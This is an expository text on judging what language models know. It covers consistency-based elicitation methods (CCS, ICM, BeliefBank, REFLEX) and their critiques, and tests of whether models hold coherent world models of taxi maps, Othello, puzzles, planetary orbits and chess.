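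Another reply appeals to agreement between independent sources. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses separately tell the same detailed story, we have good reason to believe it, because they would be unlikely to invent the same details. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. Suppose two people separately multiply the same two large numbers. Each is right half the time, and each mistake is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 wrong results. The chance that both are right is 1 in 4, while the chance that both get the same wrong result is 1 in 4,000. If they agree, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that they are right.

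The calculation assumes that each person is better than a random guesser. If both had picked one of the 1,001 results at random, the number they agreed on would be no more likely to be right than any other. Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), stresses that agreement helps only if the sources have some credibility of their own. The calculation also assumes that the two people don't make the same mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a widespread error may appear in all of them, and two answers from the same model are even less independent.

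### Looking for beliefs with contrast-consistent search

Some researchers have used consistency to find out what a model believes, as well as to test it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work even if a model's answers were deliberately misleading. They reasoned that truth follows logical rules that few other things a model represents would follow. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's activations without telling it which statements are true:

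1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. From each set of activations, subtract the average for all versions with that answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".
3. Have the probe turn each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call the number for the "Yes" version p⁺ and the number for the "No" version p⁻.
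4. Adjust the probe to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by requiring one of the numbers to be close to 0.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with the right answers scored 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", because reversing every answer leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, and pointed out that conjunctions could in principle show which output means "true".

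*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss has no special connection with truth. For any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a number ending in 7, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

- The first term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
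- One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is also 0.

A probe that detects numbers ending in 7 therefore gets a perfect score, and would answer yes to both "Is 4657 prime?" and "Is 4687 prime?" The proof shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to detect a given feature, and training may not produce a probe that does. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what the method finds in practice.

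In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. CCS results varied with the probe's random starting point, and many of the 50 probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

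A less artificial experiment added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film rather than what the review said. A probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, so the probes may not have represented her opinion itself.

In a third experiment, the examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. Two other methods that also use no labels still mostly gave the right answer.

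The consistency rule may not have contributed much even to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the rule and instead finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, about one percentage point lower than that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

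One response is to remove distracting features before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by sorting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately. This may remove the effect of an added "Banana", but it can't identify which of the remaining features is truth.

Burns had also responded that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could go through them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

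Adding more consistency rules would rule out "Banana", but not a character whose beliefs are consistent. This is the isolation objection again, since a model can represent the world of a novel as well as the real one. Checking enough arithmetic for consistency would expose a character who got every sum wrong, but CCS checks only negation, and such a character could pass that test.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

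Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the set of "true" and "false" labels that maximises

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistent pairs).

To calculate mutual predictability, the program shows the model all the labelled claims except one and records the probability the model gives to the missing label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises. The number α determines how much mutual predictability counts compared with logical consistency.

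A meaningless pattern can also be predictable. If 99 claims all have the label "true", the model will give that label a probability close to 1 for the hundredth. Suppose it gives each of the 100 labels a probability of 0.99. The natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to about −1. If an accurate set of labels is harder to predict, with a probability of 0.8 for each, the logarithms add up to about −22, so the meaningless labels score higher.

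The consistency rules are meant to prevent the model from giving every statement the same label. For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. This prevents the model from labelling every answer "true", but as stated the rule would still allow it to label every answer "false". For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. In tests without the rules, the model almost always gave every comparison the same label, but this rarely happened with questions about common misconceptions.

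Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the program starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It also corrects inconsistent pairs along the way, because the penalty in the score was too weak to eliminate them. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on labels supplied by people.

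| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

For the first two tasks, the supplied labels were the benchmarks' own answers. For the third, they were ordinary annotators' judgements, which ICM slightly outperformed. In another test, the researchers wanted poems that mentioned the sun to be labelled as better, but the model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The method finds a pattern that the model already treats as important, which may not be the one people want.

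*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows that this pattern need not be the truth. It used ICM to label how particular groups would answer survey questions. On one set of questions from many countries, predictions made using these labels as examples were 71.7% accurate, compared with 71.2% using real survey answers. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent led to worse predictions. The same method can find a coherent set of labels for each group, even though people in different countries often disagree and their opinions can't all be true.

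### Doubts about what makes it work

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) that much simpler methods performed nearly as well as ICM. They took a model's first answers, changed those that broke the consistency rules, and trained the model on the result. On the maths problems and the comparisons of responses, this almost matched training on the right answers. In a comment on Anthropic's post announcing ICM, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who worked on its follow-ups wrote that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

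Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. On the comparisons, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program finished labelling 256 examples. Someone with an answer key could have stopped it when accuracy peaked, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has one.

They found a more basic problem with the questions about misconceptions. For these questions, the program treated labels as consistent only if they correctly showed which answers to a question had the same truth value, so the consistency rule contained part of the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and all the listed answers are false. Under the rule, these answers must all get the same label, so a model that recognizes one as false labels the rest correctly without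 knowing anything about them.

All these tests used questions for which truth was an obvious pattern to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the questions harder in ways they expect to matter in real use. They tested CCS and a method that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate, but they didn't test ICM itself.

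Adding a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a maths problem made most methods more than 10 percentage points less accurate. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, probably because punctuation stands out less to the model. Almost every method sorted political statements by their political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which had no right answer in the data, as on maths.

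Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed. People most need these methods when they can't check the answers themselves, and then a coherent set of wrong labels looks the same as a coherent set of right ones.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why making a model's answers more coherent can also make them more accurate. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The model learned these probabilities from its training text, so if that text reflects the process that produces the right answers, a probable set of answers will tend to be accurate. The paper proves a guarantee of this kind for methods that also have some correct labels, but the corresponding result for methods that have none, such as ICM, is still a conjecture.

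Qiu and colleagues' measure also avoids a circularity that philosophers have debated in coherentism. Suppose a model gives each of two claims a 50% chance of being true, but raises this to 90% once it is told that the other is true. ICM predicts each label from the other, so it scores labelling both claims "true" at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Qiu and colleagues take the claims in order, so the first is predicted without the second, and the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the model treats falsehood in the same way, each method gives two "false" labels the same score as two "true" labels, so only outside information can show which pair is right.

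### Making answers consistent with a solver

Another approach, used in the belief bank that Fierro and colleagues describe, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used a program called a weighted MaxSAT solver to decide which answers to change. Changing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight, and the solver searches for the lowest total penalty.

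Suppose the model says that a swallow is a fish, with confidence 0.9, and that it has no gills, with confidence 0.6. A rule with a weight of 0.8 states that fish have gills. The solver has three options:

- keep both answers and break the rule, at a cost of 0.8
- decide that a swallow is not a fish, at a cost of 0.9
- decide that a swallow has gills, at a cost of 0.6.

The third option is cheapest, so the solver changes the one answer that was right. The answers are now consistent and both are wrong.

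More information can reverse the result. Suppose the model also outputs that a swallow is a bird, with confidence 0.7, and a rule with a weight of 1 states that nothing is both a bird and a fish. To keep "fish", the solver would now have to give up both "bird" and "no gills", for a penalty of at least 1.3. The penalty for giving up "fish" is still 0.9, so the solver does that, and all three answers are right. Repair therefore works well when a few mistakes conflict with many correct answers, but it can spread a high-confidence mistake.

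In tests on 85 plants and animals, BeliefBank made the answers more accurate as well as more consistent. Part of the gain in accuracy came from how the test was labelled. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and worked out the labels of others using the same rules that the solver enforced, so answers that followed the rules were more likely to match the labels, even where a rule had exceptions.

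*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a later system that does not need people to write the rules for each subject. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, checks whether the model rates those reasons as true, and then repeats the process for each reason. In one example, the model rated as true both that giraffes give birth to live young and that spiders do, with more confidence in the claim about spiders. Its other answers supported the claim about giraffes and conflicted with the one about spiders, so the solver rejected the spider claim and chose giraffes, the right answer.

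REFLEX made the model's answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent across three sets of questions without reducing their overall accuracy. But Kassner and colleagues don't report a general gain in accuracy, so answers can become much more consistent without becoming similarly more accurate. The rules now come from the model, so a false rule that it firmly accepts can make the solver reject a true answer.

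When a model gives 100 related answers in separate conversations and they all agree, that is some evidence of knowledge, because a model that was guessing would probably have contradicted itself. But if a solver has already removed the contradictions, the answers will agree however little the model knew, and testing them against the solver's own rules is a trivial verification.

The examiner can still learn something from the answers the model gave before the repair, or from how much the solver changed them. If it changed little, the original answers were nearly consistent. The examiner can also ask new questions that the solver's rules don't cover. The repaired answers may well deserve more trust than the originals, but only if the solver's facts and rules are correct, as they were when it used the fact that a swallow is a bird.

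## Testing whether a model has one coherent picture of a domain

Comparing a system's answers with one another can't expose a picture that is false but consistent. In some domains, an examiner can instead compare the answers with the correct picture. Board games, street maps and logic puzzles have definite rules, and given those rules, what follows from a position follows necessarily. Manhattan's streets could have been laid out differently, but given their actual layout, a taxi that leaves a certain corner and goes two blocks north and one block east can end up at only one corner.

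A world model is a system's internal picture of how a domain works, from which it derives its answers about that domain. A system without such a picture might still have learned thousands of routes or chess openings, and ordinary test questions may not reveal the difference.

### Three squares in a row

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a domain as a machine with a finite number of states. Each legal move takes the machine from its current state to exactly one next state. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. In a taxi ride, it is the current corner together with the destination. A model that has learned the machine should meet two requirements:

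- After two routes to the same state, it allows the same continuations.
- After routes to two different states, it allows some continuation in one case but not in the other.

The second requirement relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s. If two states allowed exactly the same continuations, we could merge them into one without changing which sequences are legal.

For example, suppose a counter starts on the first of three squares in a row. The move R takes it one square to the right, and W leaves it where it is. R is illegal on the third square.

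The sequences RW and WR both take the counter to square 2, so the same continuations should be legal after both. WW leaves the counter on square 1, while RW takes it to square 2. No single move distinguishes the squares, because R and W are legal on both. But the counter can make two R moves from square 1 and only one from square 2. Among continuations of up to three moves, RR, WRR and RWR reveal the difference, because each is legal from square 1, but from square 2 only its last move is illegal.

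Vafa and colleagues turn the two requirements into three measures:

- Compression is the share of pairs of routes to the same state after which the model allows exactly the same continuations.
- Distinction recall is the share of the continuations that really separate two states, such as RR, that the model allows after the first route and forbids after the second.
- Distinction precision is the share of the continuations that separate the two routes according to the model that really do separate them.

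The table compares three models of the counter. One follows the rules, and another always allows both moves. The third uses only the last three moves, and forbids R only if two of them were R. All three give W as the most likely next move. The scores are for the pairs above, using RW and WR for compression, and WW and RW for distinction.

| Model | Most likely next move is legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision |
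|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always allows both moves | 100% | 1 | 0 | No value |
| Forgetful | 100% | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The model that always allows both moves gets a perfect compression score because it treats all routes alike, so a compression score means little without a distinction score. The forgetful model allows WRR after RW because the first R is no longer in its memory by the last move. It forbids WRR after WR, so it fails on compression. It treats WW and RW differently for the continuation RR, but not for WRR or RWR.

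The first column is the usual next-step test, which checks whether a model's most likely next move is legal. The test is trivial to pass here, since W is always legal. Vafa and colleagues give a larger example based on Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

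They also prove that if a model allows exactly the legal moves in every possible position, it allows exactly the legal sequences of moves. A perfect score across all positions would therefore show that the model has a coherent picture of the game, but a model can score nearly perfectly while knowing almost nothing about it.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. They generated routes between the points and trained language models from scratch on these routes. Each route listed the start, the destination and directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. For the compression and distinction measures, a turn counted as allowed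 if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Most likely next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
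| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. The last two columns show the results when a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. With one turn in a hundred replaced, the same model failed on nearly a third of its routes. The random-walk model failed much less often, probably because its training data included many more ways of reaching each corner.

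Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They had the model produce 6,400 routes and added a new street only when no existing street could explain a turn. The resulting map included streets that left an intersection in an impossible direction and streets that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not simply random.

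The next-step test detected none of this. An untrained model scored only 3% on it, so a model has to learn something to pass, but it doesn't have to learn where the taxi is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) sorted 4,516 intersections by the directions in which a taxi can leave them and got only 104 groups. The group alone determines which turns are legal, so a model could avoid every illegal turn without any other information about the taxi's location. The random-walk model's compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two routes to the same state, but 50% when they compared whole continuations.

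### Othello and seating puzzles

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. Probes could still read the state of the board from the model's activations, and editing the board state in those activations changed which moves the model predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe worked if it looked for the current player's discs and the opponent's discs instead of black and white ones.

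Vafa and colleagues tested two models from the 2022 project, one trained on championship games and one on games with random legal moves. The models had looked similar on earlier tests, but their compression scores were 0.00 and 0.98, respectively. When a program replaced one move in ten with a random legal one, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the other model 97%. So a language model can do well on these measures. Training on random moves may not be the only reason for the difference, because the better model had probably also seen far more games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts 132,588 games in its championship collection and nearly 24 million in its synthetic one.

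The third domain was a puzzle in which three people take three seats in a row. "Ann is in the middle seat" and "Bob is two seats away from Cal" allow the same two arrangements, so any further statement that is possible after one must also be possible after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight language models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53.

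This measure is strict, because a model failed on a pair if it gave different verdicts on any of five further statements. A model that misjudged one statement in six at random would therefore score about 0.20, even if it had no systematic misunderstanding of the seats. The low scores show that the models' judgements were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that the models' picture of the puzzle was incoherent.

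### Planetary orbits

A model may have a good picture of a domain and still use it only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a model a small amount of training on a new task and looking at how it generalizes. In Othello, for example, they assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on 100 examples. If the model uses the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels when the boards differ.

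A standard language-model design trained to predict Othello moves did no better on this test than the same design untrained. Models the researchers trained to reproduce the board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves.

Another experiment in the same paper is more favourable to the models. Learning to predict moves raised the same design's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs. The answer depends on the whole board, so the model must have learned more than which moves were legal.

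Newton's law of gravitation is contingent, but planets' orbits follow from the law and the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies in their solar system. In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's formula, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the model's predictions fitted a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For four other samples, they fitted four other formulas. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

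*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to how the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the model had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned their order only roughly, so it couldn't compute distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added to make them robust. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

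- With 100 past positions, probes could read off the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.
- With only two past positions, the force was almost perfectly readable instead. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and with Newton's law these determine where it goes next.

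The model with the longer memory also predicted positions more accurately. A test only for forces would therefore fail the better predictor, even though its ellipses correctly describe the orbits. The original model's picture of space was still poor, but this result shows that an examiner who tests for one world model can miss another.

### Having a map and getting lost

Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the random-walk taxi model and could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model then chose the correct turn from the new location in more than half of the trials. A probe given the activations and a proposed turn could identify the next intersection 89% of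 the time. The model therefore had a good internal map and used it to choose turns.

Most of the model's mistakes occurred because it failed to track its position on the map. Its patterns of activity for different intersections overlap, so a weak signal for one can be confused with another. The signal was especially weak when a ride had gone on for at least 60 turns and was still far from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in rides like those used to reconstruct the map.

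Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret the compression score as mostly a measure of how hard the rest of the ride is. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, and the model placed the taxi at the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which it failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

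When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each ride, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides with detours that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, though many failures remained. Changing the training can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn reached a compression score of 0.71.

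The defence applies to only one of the three original models. In the two that learned from shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13% and 17% of the intersections. The original conclusion that those two models lacked a street map still looks right.

In one case from chess, a model seems to have the right information but makes little use of it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on lists of moves. On ordinary games, the best model chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. A program then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. All 24 models made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in only 39% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

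Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to read the board from the models' activations. An attack that chose moves to confuse the probe worked less well than the direct attack. Under this attack, about 86% of the illegal moves made by a model trained on 10 million random games were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the model's activations. In those cases, the activations contained the information needed to rule out the move, but it apparently had little influence on the model's choice.

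### Two definitions of a world model

Vafa and colleagues (2024) count a model as having recovered the domain if the sequences it allows are exactly the legal ones. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that a simple function of the network's internal activations, such as a weighted sum, can recover the state of the world. They add that the same kind of function must not be able to recover the state directly from the input, because then the network need not have learned anything. They treat whether the network's output depends on the representation as a separate question.

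A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A program that looks up every possible game of tic-tac-toe in a table allows exactly the legal moves, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. The random-walk taxi model has an internal map by their standard but fails the test of allowed sequences.

The first definition matters more to someone deciding whether to follow the taxi model's directions, because a good internal map doesn't help if the directions are wrong. The second matters more for judging what the model knows. A person who has learned the streets of Manhattan still knows them after getting lost, and the evidence that the same is true of the taxi model also shows which part of the model needs repair. But neither definition is enough for knowledge by itself, since a table could have been copied from a reliable source, and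 a map inside a network could have no effect on the network's answers.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small models trained on only one kind of sequence. The largest taxi model has 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Small models are convenient because researchers know all of their training data. But a large language model has also been trained on rulebooks, maps and computer programs, and it can write down the position after each move instead of keeping track of it internally. So we can't assume that it would lose track of the position for the same reasons.

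In a 2025 experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave the orbit problem to three large models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The researchers report that most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they may have failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

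More recent tests with maps give mixed results. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) asked models to plan paths on text maps with some squares unknown. On two such maps, GPT-5 succeeded in 100% and 93% of attempts, while the older GPT-4o failed every time. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) used true-or-false questions about mazes. On one set of four questions, GPT-5-mini was always correct for 5-by-5 mazes, but its accuracy on each question fell to between 42% and 70% for 9-by-9 mazes. Guessing would give about 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 32% and 60% on every question at every maze size, which is little or no better than guessing. Both models were small even when new. Larger mazes also require more steps, so the decline could come from accumulated errors as easily as from a bad picture of the maze.

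The newest of these tests, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), compares frontier models with Queen, a model trained to play chess and explain its play. Language models graded the explanations. Queen and OpenAI's Sol both scored 3.51 for choosing lines of play that illustrated their points, slightly below Gemini. But Queen scored only 2.76 for using concepts such as forks and pins correctly. A system can evidently find good moves to show and still describe them wrongly, which a test of legal moves would not detect.

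An examiner could also give a current model the compression test directly. Two orders of opening moves often lead to the same chess position. The examiner could present each order in a separate conversation and ask whether the same series of further moves is legal. Repeating each question would help distinguish random errors from a consistent difference between the answers for the two orders.

### When a rough picture is enough

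A model doesn't always need the whole structure. The taxi model trained on shortest routes gives excellent directions without a proper map, as long as no streets are closed. Confusing two intersections may also be harmless. In the random-walk model, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so if the model confuses them, its next turn will often still be legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that it could then use its record of recent positions to recover.

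The rough picture fails when the task depends on a difference it leaves out. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves can have different numbers of black discs, and two corners with the same exits can lead to different streets. The school rule for primes likewise groups 4657 with 4687 because neither is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That is all a pupil needs to know to cancel those factors from a fraction, but deciding which of the two numbers is prime requires a picture that separates them.
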